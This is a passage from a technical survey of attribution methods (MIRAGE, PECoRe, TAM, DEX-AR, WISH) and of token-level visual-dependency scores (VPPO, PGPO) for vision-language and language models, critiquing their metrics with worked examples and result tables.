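Without translation, TRUE agreed with the annotators on only 33.8% of the Bengali examples and 50.0% of the Telugu ones. MIRAGE needs no translation because it uses the predictions of the multilingual model that wrote the answers. Calibration added 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points. Even the relative cut-off came within a percentage point of TRUE with translation, but short factual answers suit this cut-off well, since a few tokens usually contain the fact. Raw agreement also depends on the mix of labels. If nine documents in ten did not support the answer, a method that never cited anything would reach 90% agreement.

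The second test used ELI5, a set of open-ended questions that need answers of several sentences. Qi and colleagues had the two models write answers with citations, then removed the citations and had MIRAGE add its own, so both methods worked on the same text. These answers had no human labels, so the researchers used TRUE to judge the citations. Precision falls when a citation does not support its sentence, recall falls when a sentence lacks the support it needs, and F1 combines the two.

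| Model | Source of citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | the model itself | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B | MIRAGE, top 5% | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | the model itself | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA 2 7B Chat | MIRAGE, top 5% | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE clearly improved the citations for Zephyr. For LLaMA 2, it found more of the needed support but added many citations that TRUE rejected, and the overall gain was small. Much of the gain in recall probably came about because the models had often failed to cite anything. Later models may follow citation instructions better, which would shrink MIRAGE's advantage.

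In a later comparison, Li and colleagues measured how often several methods identified the sentence that contained the answer. Their method was about 10.7% more accurate on average than the alternatives, which included MIRAGE. MIRAGE was at some disadvantage because the researchers had to add up its token scores to rank sentences.

### Why agreement is not proof of reliance

The annotators of XOR-AttriQA judged whether documents supported the answer, without knowing how the model had produced it. Their agreement with MIRAGE is still useful evidence, because if the gradients in the second stage were mostly noise, they would be unlikely to identify the documents that people consider relevant. The first stage doesn't need this confirmation because it directly measures how the predictions change without the documents.

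However, a method that perfectly identified the evidence a model used would disagree with human annotators whenever the model used the wrong evidence. Sarti and colleagues found a likely case in a text about a king and a Madam Elizabeth, whom a mob of market women forced back to Paris. The next sentence refers to the pair as "they". The correct French translation is "ils", but the model wrote the feminine "elles", and PECoRe traced the pronoun to the market women. No annotator would mark the market women as the right evidence for the pronoun, but they may well have misled the model. Sarti and colleagues therefore describe their evaluation as a test of plausibility.

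People can also agree with a citation when the model could have made the statement without the cited document. In one experiment, Wallat and colleagues took statements from a model's earlier answers and inserted them into random documents. The model cited these documents in 116 of 936 cases (12%). An annotator would have to accept such a citation because the document now contains the statement, even though the model had produced the statement before it was given the document.

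In one MIRAGE example, Qi and colleagues conflate whether a document supports a sentence with whether the model used that document to write it. Asked about library alarms, a model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. The third document says only that a code can stop the siren after someone has set it off by accident. TRUE and the model itself both cited this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues consider MIRAGE correct because the document does not support the sentence. But a model that had misread the document might have written the same sentence, so the lack of support is not evidence that the model did not use the document, though the low sensitivity scores are.

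A better test would compare MIRAGE's citations with how the answer changes when each document is altered. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) applies this standard to models' own statements about what they relied on. A statement is accurate if it matches the measured influence of a piece of information on the answer, and wrong if it omits information that had an influence or names information that had none. Counting these two errors for MIRAGE would show how often its citations match what the model relied on, without people having to judge whether the documents support the answer.

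### Filtering documents with PECoRe

Researchers can also use PECoRe's attributions to choose what a model reads. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, had language models answer questions in three stages, with a first answer, a critique of it and a final decision. The questions, from HotpotQA and WikiHop, require combining facts from several passages. In one version, the small model Phi-3-mini and PECoRe first filtered the passages. PECoRe identified the most influential tokens, for instance the top 5%, and the program kept only the sentences that contained at least one. Candussio hoped this would select relevant sentences more accurately than a summary or a prompt asking for the relevant parts.

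The filter keeps what influenced Phi-3-mini, which may not be what is needed to answer the question. If the model relied on the wrong sentence, the filter keeps that sentence and may remove the one with the correct answer before the critique stage. The filter may also remove a fact that Phi-3-mini had already learned, because reading it again had too little influence on the model. That could hurt the other models in the experiment, which included Gemma and Llama models and may not have learned the same facts. Candussio found that the full three-stage pipeline gave better answers than direct prompting or a single round of step-by-step reasoning, but this comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

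## Image heat maps for articles and prepositions

In PECoRe's example, the French pronoun "elles" depended on the preceding text. Researchers disagree about whether an English article can similarly depend on a photograph. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats any highlighted region on a function word's heat map as an error. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) found that the map for "a" in "a horse" can cover the horse before the model has written "horse". If that finding is right, an article's attributions are not always noise, and a faithfulness score cannot always safely discard them.

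### How TAM subtracts earlier words

The Token Activation Map (TAM) method produces a separate heat map for each generated word. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. TAM takes these vectors from the model's last layer and multiplies each by the weights the model uses to score the word as a possible next token. Patches with high products light up on the map.

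These raw maps also pick up related words. In one example, the map for "fork" highlights a plate that the caption mentioned earlier. TAM estimates this interference from the maps of the preceding words and subtracts it:

refined map = [ filter( Aᵢ − s · Σₖ wₖAₖ ) ]₊

Aᵢ is the raw map of word i, and the sum runs over every earlier word k in the prompt and the answer. The weight wₖ is higher for words more closely related to word i, and zero for earlier copies of the same word. The number s scales the sum to match Aᵢ as closely as possible. The filter removes isolated bright patches, and the outer bracket sets negative values to zero.

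Suppose the raw map for "fork" has a value of 0.6 on the plate and 0.5 on the fork, while the weighted sum of the earlier maps has 0.8 and 0.1. The best scale is about 0.82. Without the filter, subtraction gives −0.05 for the plate, which is set to zero, and 0.42 for the fork.

### A score that rewards blank maps

Li and colleagues evaluate function words with a metric called Func-IoU. An automatic threshold divides each noun's map into highlighted and background areas. The metric averages these thresholds over the nouns in a caption and applies the average to the function words' maps. The score is the share of the image below the threshold, so a blank map scores 100% and a map that highlights 30% of the image scores 70%.

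A method that never highlighted anything would get a perfect Func-IoU score. Li and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of Func-IoU and Obj-IoU, the overlap between a noun's map and the outline of the object it names. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-2B on captions for photographs from the COCO dataset.

| Version of the method | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw maps | 21.2% | 51.9% | 30.1% |
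| With subtraction only | 22.4% | 69.0% | 33.8% |
| With the filter only | 24.8% | 43.3% | 31.6% |
| With both (TAM) | 27.4% | 68.4% | 39.1% |

The subtraction accounts for the whole gain on function words. On two other datasets, the full method raised Func-IoU from 62% to 89% and from 49% to 93%. These gains show that TAM produces emptier maps for function words. They don't show that the model ignored the image when it wrote those words, because Func-IoU is calculated on the assumption that it did.

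Li and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They reject tests that hide parts of the image because the model would then write a different text, leaving no common word to compare. PECoRe avoids this problem by keeping the text fixed, and the same approach works for images.

The choice of function words also affects the score. TAM's list includes articles, conjunctions, pronouns and modal verbs such as "can", but leaves out prepositions and numbers because they concern location and quantity. The list has no category for "is", although Li and colleagues give "is" as an example of a word that nobody can read from an image. It includes "she", so a method loses points for highlighting the woman "she" refers to.

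*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) points out a further limitation: in most of these models, the image vectors stay the same while the model writes, because the image comes before the text and each position can draw only on earlier positions. TAM's raw map for "cat" is therefore the same both times in the caption "A gray cat is sitting next to an orange cat". By the same reasoning, the raw map for "a" cannot depend on whether a horse or a racket comes next. The subtraction can make two maps for "a" differ, but only by removing what earlier words highlighted. A blank TAM map is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use the horse when it wrote "a".

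### How DEX-AR separates visual from linguistic words

DEX-AR instead uses signals that change with every word. Each layer of the model contains attention heads, which assign weights that determine how much the current position draws on each image patch and each earlier word. DEX-AR calculates how strongly the chosen word's score responds to changes in these weights. A head contributes to the heat map only if its largest response for an image patch exceeds its largest response for a piece of text, and its contribution is weighted by the difference.

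A similar comparison separates visual words from purely linguistic ones:

δ = [ largest image response − largest text response ]₊

Here each maximum covers all heads and layers. DEX-AR multiplies each word's map by that word's δ when it combines the maps into one for the whole sentence. If "racket" has an image response of 0.50 and a text response of 0.20, its map gets a weight of 0.30. If "the" has responses of 0.05 and 0.40, its map gets a weight of zero and adds nothing to the combined map.

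The weight compares a word's image response with its text response, so it does not directly measure how much the word depends on the image. A word with an image response of 0.50 and a text response of 0.55 also gets a δ of zero, although the image influenced it strongly.

In one example, a model describing a pile of old belongings generates the word "suitcase" as two tokens, "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlights the suitcases, while the map for "case" is almost blank. Bousselham and colleagues conclude that the model predicted "case" mainly from "suit". A single noun can therefore contain both a visual and a linguistic token, so a list of function words would miss some linguistic tokens.

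The test of the weighting used sentences such as "I see a bus as well as a car as well as a person", built from the known contents of photographs. The object names were labelled as content and the connecting words as filler. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, weighting the words by δ raised the share of the explanation that fell on the right regions from 45% to 93%. Weighting the heads as well raised it to 95%.

This test shows that δ is much lower for phrases such as "as well as" than for "bus". But like Func-IoU, it assumes that function words are unrelated to the image. The "a" in "a bus" is part of the fixed sentence template, so any image region the method assigns to it counts as a mistake.

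### WISH ranks heads by what happens without them

Two of DEX-AR's developers, Bousselham and Kuehne, later worked on WISH, which abandons this assumption. WISH first looks for the heads that matter for a particular word. One could find them by blocking each head's view of the image in turn and measuring how far the word's score falls, but the models have more than a thousand heads. WISH estimates the fall instead:

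head score = Σⱼ Aⱼ(Gⱼ − Ḡ) / (1 − Σⱼ Aⱼ)

Aⱼ is the share of the head's attention that goes to patch j, and Gⱼ is the rate at which the word's score rises with that share. Ḡ is the average of these rates over all patches and words, weighted by attention. The sums cover only patches with a rate above this average, because these patches favour the word. The denominator accounts for the attention that moves to the remaining patches and words after blocking.

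Suppose a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the horse, with a rate of 2.0, and 0.7 to everything else, with a rate of 0.5. The weighted average is 0.95, and the head's score is 0.3 × (2.0 − 0.95) / 0.7 = 0.45. The weighted average falls by the same amount, from 0.95 to 0.5, when the horse is no longer available.

The estimates ranked the heads almost exactly as real blocking did, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.999 in each of six models. WISH sorts the heads by score and keeps those that come before the curve of sorted scores flattens. For the word "sheep" in one caption, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. WISH then combines the maps from the kept heads, using a median to limit the effect of outliers, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

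Wahba and colleagues checked that the selected heads matter by blocking them all at once. This lowered the log-probability of nouns in captions of photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with outlined objects, by 0.21 to 0.88, depending on the model. Blocking the same number of random heads changed it by at most 0.04. They do not report this check for function words, where it would have tested their claim most directly.

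### Two tests of looking ahead

Wahba and colleagues call the effect "look-ahead grounding". In their example, a caption describes a woman in a green vest leading a horse. WISH's map for the opening "A" highlights the woman, and its map for the later "a" highlights the horse. TAM's maps for both articles are nearly empty, and DEX-AR's are diffuse.

Function-Word Perturbation (FWP) measures whether the region highlighted for a function word matters for the noun that follows. The researchers replace the highest-ranked patches with a uniform colour, keep the text fixed and record how far the noun's log-probability falls. They then repeat this with the maps of the caption's other function words:

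FWP = fall with the word's own map − average fall with the other function words' maps

Suppose the log-probability of "horse" falls by 1.2 when the researchers hide the patches highlighted for "a", and by 0.5 when they hide those highlighted for "A". FWP is the difference, 0.7. It would be zero if both articles had the same map. They repeat the calculation with different shares of the image hidden, from 0% to 90%, and average the results.

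Function-Word Segmentation (FWS) measures, without any such intervention, how much a function word's map overlaps with the outline of the object the word introduces. It then subtracts the map's average overlap with the other objects introduced in the caption. A positive result means that the map overlaps more with the right object than it does, on average, with the others.

Both tests used 2,984 nouns from captions that the six models wrote for PASCAL VOC photographs. Each caption introduced at least two objects. The table gives FWP in units of log-probability and FWS in percentage points.

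| Model | Nouns | FWP, WISH | FWP, TAM | FWP, DEX-AR | FWS, WISH | FWS, TAM | FWS, DEX-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 375 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 2.71 | 2.50 | 1.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 508 | 0.19 | −0.05 | 0.06 | 2.95 | −0.62 | 1.37 |
| GLM-4.6V | 537 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 2.03 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| BakLLaVA | 499 | 0.54 | −0.13 | 0.05 | 2.56 | −0.70 | 0.58 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 544 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 3.40 | 1.04 | 0.62 |
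| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | 521 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 2.45 | 3.08 | 0.86 |
| Average | | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 2.68 | 1.05 | 0.77 |

WISH's average FWP of 0.52 is substantial. It means that hiding the region highlighted for a function word makes the following noun about 40% less probable than hiding the regions highlighted for the others does. The average was also positive for all six other methods compared, including simple attention weights at 0.34, so the finding does not depend on how WISH chooses heads.

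The FWS results are much weaker. On a scale of 0 to 100, WISH's maps overlapped with the introduced object by only 2.68 points more than with the others. Its maps for nouns overlap with the objects they name by about 22 points on the same measure. The map for "a" that covers the horse is therefore unusually clear for a function word.

### Which function words?

The tests covered four types of word: determiners such as "a" and "the", prepositions, conjunctions such as "and", and numerals. Wahba and colleagues averaged the four types with equal weight and did not publish separate results for each, so readers cannot tell from their figures whether articles behave like the rest.

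This matters because two of the types can describe the scene. In another of their examples, a caption begins "Three children are joyfully riding on a black motorcycle". "Three" gives the number of children, and "on" describes where they are. A model would need the image to get either word right, whether or not it looks ahead. TAM's developers leave both types off its list for much the same reason, so they could accept these results without changing their view of articles.

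The selection also reduces the number of articles, because Wahba and colleagues kept only the first function word that introduced each object. In "on a black motorcycle", they tested "on" and dropped "a". Settling the disagreement with TAM would require separate results for determiners, and ideally for "a" and "the" alone.

### The effect on the function word itself

FWP measures what happens to "horse" rather than "a", so a map could score well just by highlighting the horse, even if the horse had played no part in the choice of "a". Wahba and colleagues therefore ran a separate deletion test, in which they again hid the patches highlighted for each function word but recorded the fall in that word's own log-probability. The table shows the area under the resulting curve for WISH, next to the same measure for nouns in PASCAL VOC captions.

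| Model | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 2.98 | 1.99 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.01 | 2.71 |
| GLM-4.6V | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| BakLLaVA | 1.40 | 3.36 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | 1.26 | 1.98 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2 | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| Average | 1.57 | 2.21 |

The average for function words means they typically kept only about a fifth of their probability. In Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V, they lost even more than nouns did, although the two columns cover different sets of words. This is evidence of dependence, and it contradicts the idea that the model writes function words from grammar alone.

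The deletion test is weaker evidence that the model looks ahead to a particular object. Unlike FWP, it does not subtract the effect of hiding other regions. With much of the photograph hidden, an entirely different caption might become more likely, which would lower the probability of "a" along with the rest of the sentence. A stricter version would check whether hiding the horse lowers the probability of "a" more than hiding the woman does.

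The words in this test also come at points where a caption could continue in several ways. After "A woman leads", the model might write "a", "two" or "her". At the start of a caption, "The" or "A" is likely whatever the photograph shows, so comparing predictions with and without the image can give a score near zero, as it did for "The" in the first tennis example. The two results are compatible because the image can influence the choice of some function words but not others.

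### Bright maps from small numbers

A heat map for "a" can look as intense as one for "horse" even if the image had far less influence on it. WISH rescales every word's map separately:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose the values for "a" are 0.001 on the sky, 0.002 on the woman and 0.003 on the horse, while those for "horse" are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. After rescaling, both maps have the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The hundredfold difference disappears, and the two words appear to depend equally on the photograph. Only a map whose values are all equal stays blank. A rescaled map therefore shows where a word's attribution lies, but not how much the word depends on the image.

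DEX-AR rescales its word maps in the same way, although δ restores some of the difference in strength when DEX-AR combines the maps. TAM displays image patches and preceding words on one scale, so the image stays faint if the text was much more relevant. Func-IoU also keeps differences in strength, because it applies the same threshold to function words as to nouns.

TAM's scores and WISH's maps contradict each other less than they seem to, because TAM measures whether the map for "a" is bright compared with the maps for nouns, while WISH shows where the map for "a" is brightest. A faint map can still centre on the horse. But TAM's brightness doesn't directly measure how much a word depends on the image either, since it reflects how well the image vectors match the word, not how much the word's probability changes.

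Rescaling does not affect the tests that hide patches, because they use only the order of the patches. But this means the tests also ignore how large the values are. A map with tiny values can select the same 10% or 90% of the image to hide as a map with large values. The size of the effect has to come from the change in probability, and for function words only the deletion test measures that.

### Preparing a noun is not making a claim

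An article most likely depends on the image because the model has already partly selected the next noun. English sometimes requires this, since the article must be "an" before "umpire" but "a" before "racket". Wahba and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that language models' internal states contain information about words they have not yet written. If a horse in the image makes "a horse" a likely continuation, it also makes "a" more likely.

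In *Gaze Heads* (2026), Gandikota and Bau provide independent evidence that models attend to what they are describing. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and looked for heads whose attention moved to whichever panel a question asked about. When they redirected the top 100 of the model's 1,152 heads to another panel, the answer described that panel 83% of the time, against 17% expected by chance. *Gaze Heads* also reports that, in photographs, these heads concentrate on the region the model is currently describing.

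An article inside such a description could therefore have a map of the object simply because the heads keep attending to that region for the whole phrase. But Gandikota and Bau averaged the attention over whole stretches of text, so their maps do not show what happens at each article. They also found no comparably steerable set of heads in the LLaVA family. LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest FWP in Wahba and colleagues' tests, but the closely related BakLLaVA scored about as high as Qwen3-VL, so the two studies' results only partly agree.

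Even if "a" depends on the horse, readers can check almost nothing about it against the photograph, because "a" indicates a single thing and the noun specifies what it is. In another example from Wahba and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 describes "a pie tin with a knife in it", although the photograph shows scissors and no knife. WISH's map for "knife" lies on the scissors. If the model was already preparing "knife" when it wrote the preceding "a", the map for that "a" might lie on the scissors too, but only "knife" would be false.

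The word "a" can therefore depend on the image without being supported by it in any useful sense. "Evidence-grounded" is an awkward label for the word because it gives the reader no evidence about the image, even if the image helped to produce it.

### When to use a fixed list

Whether to remove function words with a fixed list depends on the purpose. Researchers checking whether an explanation is true of the photograph can safely skip "a", "the" and "and", because this removes no checkable claim. But the list has to be short, and prepositions, numerals and some determiners should stay in the text. In "There is no umpire in the chair", for example, "no" reverses the claim, but part-of-speech software usually puts it in the same category as "the".

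To find out where the image influenced the text, researchers should measure how each word's probability changes when they hide the relevant region, and use heat maps only to choose that region. A word list is the wrong tool because it assumes the answer, as Func-IoU does, and so would hide any sign of looking ahead.

Faithfulness scores such as Ambsdorf's and CC-SHAP are a harder case. If the attributions for "a" are noise, using a list to remove it improves the score. If they highlight the horse, they repeat the evidence for the noun, and a score that weights every word equally counts the horse twice. Removing the article would be reasonable in both cases, since the noun remains. The small FWS differences suggest that most articles fall somewhere in between. Researchers could publish the score with and without the listed words to show how far the conclusion depends on the list.

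A list also has to suit the language. As Wahba and colleagues note, Arabic attaches its definite article to the noun, while Chinese and Japanese have no articles and use classifiers when counting. Even in English, a list works on whole words, so it would keep the "case" in "suitcase", a fragment that DEX-AR identified as almost purely linguistic.

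## How much each word of visual reasoning depends on the image

Since 2025, developers have used a simpler comparison than WISH's deletion test to train vision-language models that reason in text before they answer. They damage or remove the whole image instead of hiding selected regions. A model may write several hundred tokens about a geometry problem, where an angle read from the diagram depends on the image but much of the rest follows from the text. The developers call the score this comparison gives each token its visual dependency.

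### Concentrating training on words that need the image

*Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO). It modifies a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks only the final answer. The model writes several responses to the same question, and each earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The unmodified method makes every token of a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so "therefore" receives the same signal as an angle read from a diagram.

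VPPO gives each token the score

S = KL( P(· | image, text so far) ‖ P(· | damaged image, text so far) ),

where the text so far consists of the question and the words already written. One round of training has five steps:

1. The model writes eight responses to each question.
2. For each response, the program divides the image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and blackens each patch with a probability of one half.
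3. The model processes the same response again with the damaged image, and the program computes S for every token.
4. The program multiplies the response's advantage by a factor that rises with the response's average score, starting from 0.9 for the lowest average in the batch.
5. Only the 40% of tokens with the highest scores in each response contribute to the update.

The factor in the fourth step applies to negative advantages too, so training discourages a wrong answer more strongly if the response relied heavily on the image.

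The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and geometry. GRPO is the standard method described above. DAPO refines it, and VPPO builds on DAPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.3% | 57.0% |
| GRPO | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| DAPO | 55.0% | 63.5% |
| VPPO | 57.5% | 64.6% |

Most of the 19.2-point gain that Huang and colleagues emphasise, measured against the untrained 7B model, comes from reinforcement learning in general. VPPO scores 2.5 points higher than DAPO with the smaller model and 1.1 points higher with the larger one. Running the model a second time lengthens training by about 10%, and DAPO did not improve when given the same extra time.

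As a control, Huang and colleagues trained the model on a random 40% of tokens. This gave 54.8%, compared with 57.1% for the 40% with the highest visual dependency. Neither version used the factor from the fourth step. Training on the tokens the model was most uncertain about gave 55.7%. The visual dependency score therefore identifies tokens that are useful to train on, but these results don't show that the model needed the image to write them.

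The gains also vary with the training setup. In *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, Cho, Park and Park (2026) trained the 7B model on 2,101 geometry problems and found almost no difference between VPPO (42.01%) and GRPO (41.98%). Their training was much shorter, and may have been too short for VPPO to help. *PEAR* (2026), a later method, combines visual dependency with uncertainty. For a 3B model, weighting tokens by visual dependency alone raised average accuracy from GRPO's 41.3% to 42.5%. Uncertainty alone gave 44.9%, and the combination gave 46.3%.

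### An estimate that uses only the chosen word

Huang and colleagues also trained the 7B model with other ways of scoring the tokens. Jensen–Shannon divergence gave 56.9%, close to the 57.5% for KL divergence. The fall in the chosen token's probability gave only 50.3%, worse than DAPO without any selection. They explain that this measure ignores changes in other tokens' probabilities.

That explanation may not hold. To save memory, Huang and colleagues estimated the KL divergence with a "low-variance" function from their training software. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, built on VPPO with the same software and give the formula for their own low-variance estimate:

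estimate = q/p − 1 − log(q/p)

Here p is the generated token's probability with the image, and q is its probability without the image. Averaged over many tokens drawn from the model's predictions with the image, the estimate equals the KL divergence. If VPPO's function is the same, as its name suggests, both measures use the same two probabilities, so the probabilities of other tokens in the vocabulary cannot explain the gap. Unlike the fall in probability, the estimate depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and is never negative.

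An estimate that is right on average can badly misjudge a single word. In the first tennis example, the photograph raises the probability of "woman" from 0.20 to 0.80 and lowers that of "man" from 0.40 to 0.05. The KL divergence at this position is 0.86 whichever word the model writes, but the estimate is 0.64 for "woman" and 4.92 for "man". The false word, which the photograph made less likely, scores nearly eight times as high as the true one. Such errors are tolerable in training, which averages over a very large number of tokens. For judging individual words of an explanation, it is better to compute the full divergence and also record whether the image raised or lowered the chosen word's probability.

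### What the image adds to the text so far

Ye and colleagues argue that the score measures information. If H stands for entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction, the information that an image adds about the next token is

information = H(next token | text so far) − H(next token | image, text so far).

Both entropies are averages of −log P. Subtracting one from the other leaves the average of the logarithm of P(token | image, text) / P(token | text), and for a given image and text, that average is a KL divergence. Therefore

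information = E[ KL( P(· | image, text) ‖ P(· | text) ) ],

where E is the average over images and texts. The score for one image and one text is a single term of this average.

The fall in entropy would be a poor score for a single image. Suppose the model gives "man" a probability of 0.95 without the photograph and "woman" 0.95 with it. The entropy is the same both times, but the KL divergence is 2.65.

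The equation requires P(· | text) to be the average of the model's predictions over all the images that could accompany the text. Ye and colleagues instead use the model's prediction with the image hidden, which can differ from that average. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-OPSD*, prove an identity that gives the size of the discrepancy, although they use it for a different purpose. If P̄ is the average prediction and Q is any other prediction, then

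E[ KL(P ‖ Q) ] = E[ KL(P ‖ P̄) ] + KL(P̄ ‖ Q).

The first term on the right is the information from the image, and the second is an excess that depends on Q. Suppose half of the photographs that fit a text show a woman and half show a man, and the model gives the right word a probability of 0.90 each time. The average prediction is 0.50 for each word, and the image adds 0.37 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the model predicts "man" with a probability of 0.80 without an image, the expected score is 0.59. The additional 0.22 comes from the model's bias towards "man". The expected score is therefore an upper limit on the information, and the two are equal only if the model's prediction without an image matches the average.

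### Graded weights instead of a selection

VPPO either uses a token in the update or ignores it. Ye and colleagues' method, Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization (PGPO), gives each token a weight. It first compresses the scores to log(1 + S), so that a few extreme values don't dominate, and rescales them within each response to run from 0 to 1. Call the result v. The weight is

v / 0.4 if v is below 0.4,

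1 + 2 · (v − 0.4) / 0.6 otherwise.

Finally, PGPO rescales the weights to average 1 within the response, so the total signal stays the same. The table applies both methods to five tokens with invented scores and leaves out VPPO's factor for the whole response.

| Token | Score S | Weight in VPPO | Weight in PGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| "is" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 |
| "angle" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
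| "OAB" | 1.0 | 1 | 1.27 |
| "25" | 3.0 | 1 | 2.86 |

In Ye and colleagues' tests, PGPO averaged 54.7% with the 7B model and 46.0% with a 3B model, compared with 54.1% and 45.3% for VPPO. Most of the benefit seems to come from reducing the weight of low-scoring tokens. On one benchmark, doing only this raised the 3B model's accuracy from 58.8% with DAPO to 60.3%, while only boosting high-scoring tokens raised it to 59.0%.

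Both methods compare tokens only within a response, so they share a weakness with PECoRe's relative cut-off. Even when the image hardly affects a response, VPPO selects 40% of the tokens, and PGPO gives the highest-scoring token the largest weight.

### Most of the score falls on a few words

Huang and colleagues scored how much each token in a 7B model's responses depended on the image, using problems that rely heavily on a diagram. The number of tokens fell roughly exponentially as the score rose. Cho and colleagues scored tokens in responses to geometry problems by comparing predictions with and without the image. They selected the top 3% of tokens in each response, rounding up, which gave 33,180 of 1,050,423 reasoning tokens, or 3.2%. These tokens held 74.1% of the total score, and on average each scored nearly 90 times as high as an unselected token.

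The true concentration is probably somewhat lower, because Cho and colleagues also used a low-variance estimate of the divergence. Estimates for single tokens still vary around the true value, so selecting the tokens with the highest estimates favours those whose divergence is overestimated.

High scores tend to fall on words with visual content. Ye and colleagues found higher average scores for numbers, nouns, verbs and adjectives than for other words in a 3B model's mathematical reasoning. They also had GPT-5 mark the words that nobody could infer without seeing the image, and these scored higher than the rest.

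The concentration of the score in a few tokens may also explain why two papers seem to disagree about connecting words. In one geometry solution, Huang and colleagues highlight the top 40% of tokens, which include "Since" and "Therefore", and conclude that the logical structure of the proof also depends on the image. *PEAR* describes the same words as important for the reasoning but only weakly dependent on the image. If about 3% of tokens hold three quarters of the score, most of the top 40% must have low scores, so "Since" can be among them without depending much on the diagram. The model may also be preparing to state a fact from the diagram when it writes "Since", which could give the word a modest score, as with look-ahead grounding in articles.

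### Near-zero scores for function words

Li and colleagues compared two runs of ThinkMorph, a model that can generate intermediate images while it reasons, such as a picture of a completed jigsaw. Both runs contained the original image, the question and the same written response. One run also contained intermediate images and two short instructions about how to use them. Li and colleagues report that the KL divergence between the two runs' predictions is near zero for function words, but they did not compare predictions with and without the original image.

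The near-zero scores therefore mean that the additional images hardly changed the model's predictions of function words when it already had the original image. An article or preposition could depend strongly on the original image and still score zero, because the model had that image both times. The result is compatible with Wahba and colleagues' deletion test, in which hiding parts of a photograph made some function words much less likely.

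In the sample responses that Li and colleagues show, numbers and words such as "left", "statue" and "bench" had high scores, but they give no averages by part of speech. They attribute the whole divergence to the additional images, although the instructions could also have changed the predictions. The divergence averaged 4.64 nats per token over 1,000 examples, about fifty times the 0.09 that Huang and colleagues found for responses to diagram problems. The models, tasks and calculations differ, but the gap is large enough to justify repeating the test with the instructions in both runs.

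### Black patches or no image at all

The score also depends on what replaces the image. With half of its patches black, a photograph of a tennis player usually still shows a woman, whereas one black patch can cover the number beside an angle. Suppose the probability of "woman" is 0.80 with the original photograph, 0.70 with the black patches and 0.20 without any image. The probability of "25" in a diagram is 0.95 with the original and 0.10 in both other cases. Treating all other words as a single alternative gives these scores:

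| Word | Half the patches black | No image |
|---|---|---|
| "woman" | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| "25" | 1.99 | 1.99 |

When black patches cover parts of the image, "25" scores almost 80 times as high as "woman", but when the whole image is removed, it scores only 2.4 times as high. Adding black patches mainly identifies words that depend on small details, while removing the image also identifies words that the model could get from a rough impression of the scene.

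A word's score also depends partly on chance. VPPO draws a new set of black patches for each response, so "25" can score high in one response and near zero in another, depending on whether the patches cover the number. This may not matter much for training, but a score for a particular word should be an average over several sets of patches.

Ye and colleagues point out that deleting the image from the input shifts the position of all the text after it, which could change the predictions for reasons unrelated to what the image shows. They therefore keep the image in place but prevent the model from using it when processing the text. Even then, a question about a diagram the model can't see is unlike most of its training data, and this mismatch can raise the scores of words that have little to do with the image.

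Huang and colleagues compared four ways of damaging the image, but only by the accuracy of the trained model. Accuracy was 57.5% with black patches, 56.5% with visual noise, and 56.4% with either blurring or an entirely grey image. These small differences do not show whether the four methods select the same tokens. Comparing how the methods rank the tokens in the same responses would answer this without further training.

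### Dependence falls over long answers

Jian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Look Again, Think Slowly*, measured how dependence changes as a response gets longer. They compared predictions with and without the image using the Hellinger distance,

distance = √( ½ · Σ (√P(w) − √Q(w))² ),

which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no word in common. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, the distance fell sharply as the models wrote more. The share of attention on the image fell too, to between 20% and 30% of its initial level after roughly 300 tokens, although attention weights do not directly measure dependence.

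One of the models, OpenVLThinker, was trained with reinforcement learning and depended on the image less than the Qwen2.5-VL model it started from. Reinforcement learning does not always lead to lower dependence, however. Ye and colleagues found that average dependence rose steadily during training with PGPO, while it levelled off late in training with DAPO.

Jian and colleagues conclude that the models rarely return to the image to check their reasoning. They trained a model, Reflection-V, on examples of reasoning that repeatedly refers back to the image, and rewarded it for keeping its attention on the image in the second half of a response. It answered 61.3% of the MMMU questions correctly, compared with 54.3% for the model it started from. Trained without the attention reward, it still scored 60.1%, so most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

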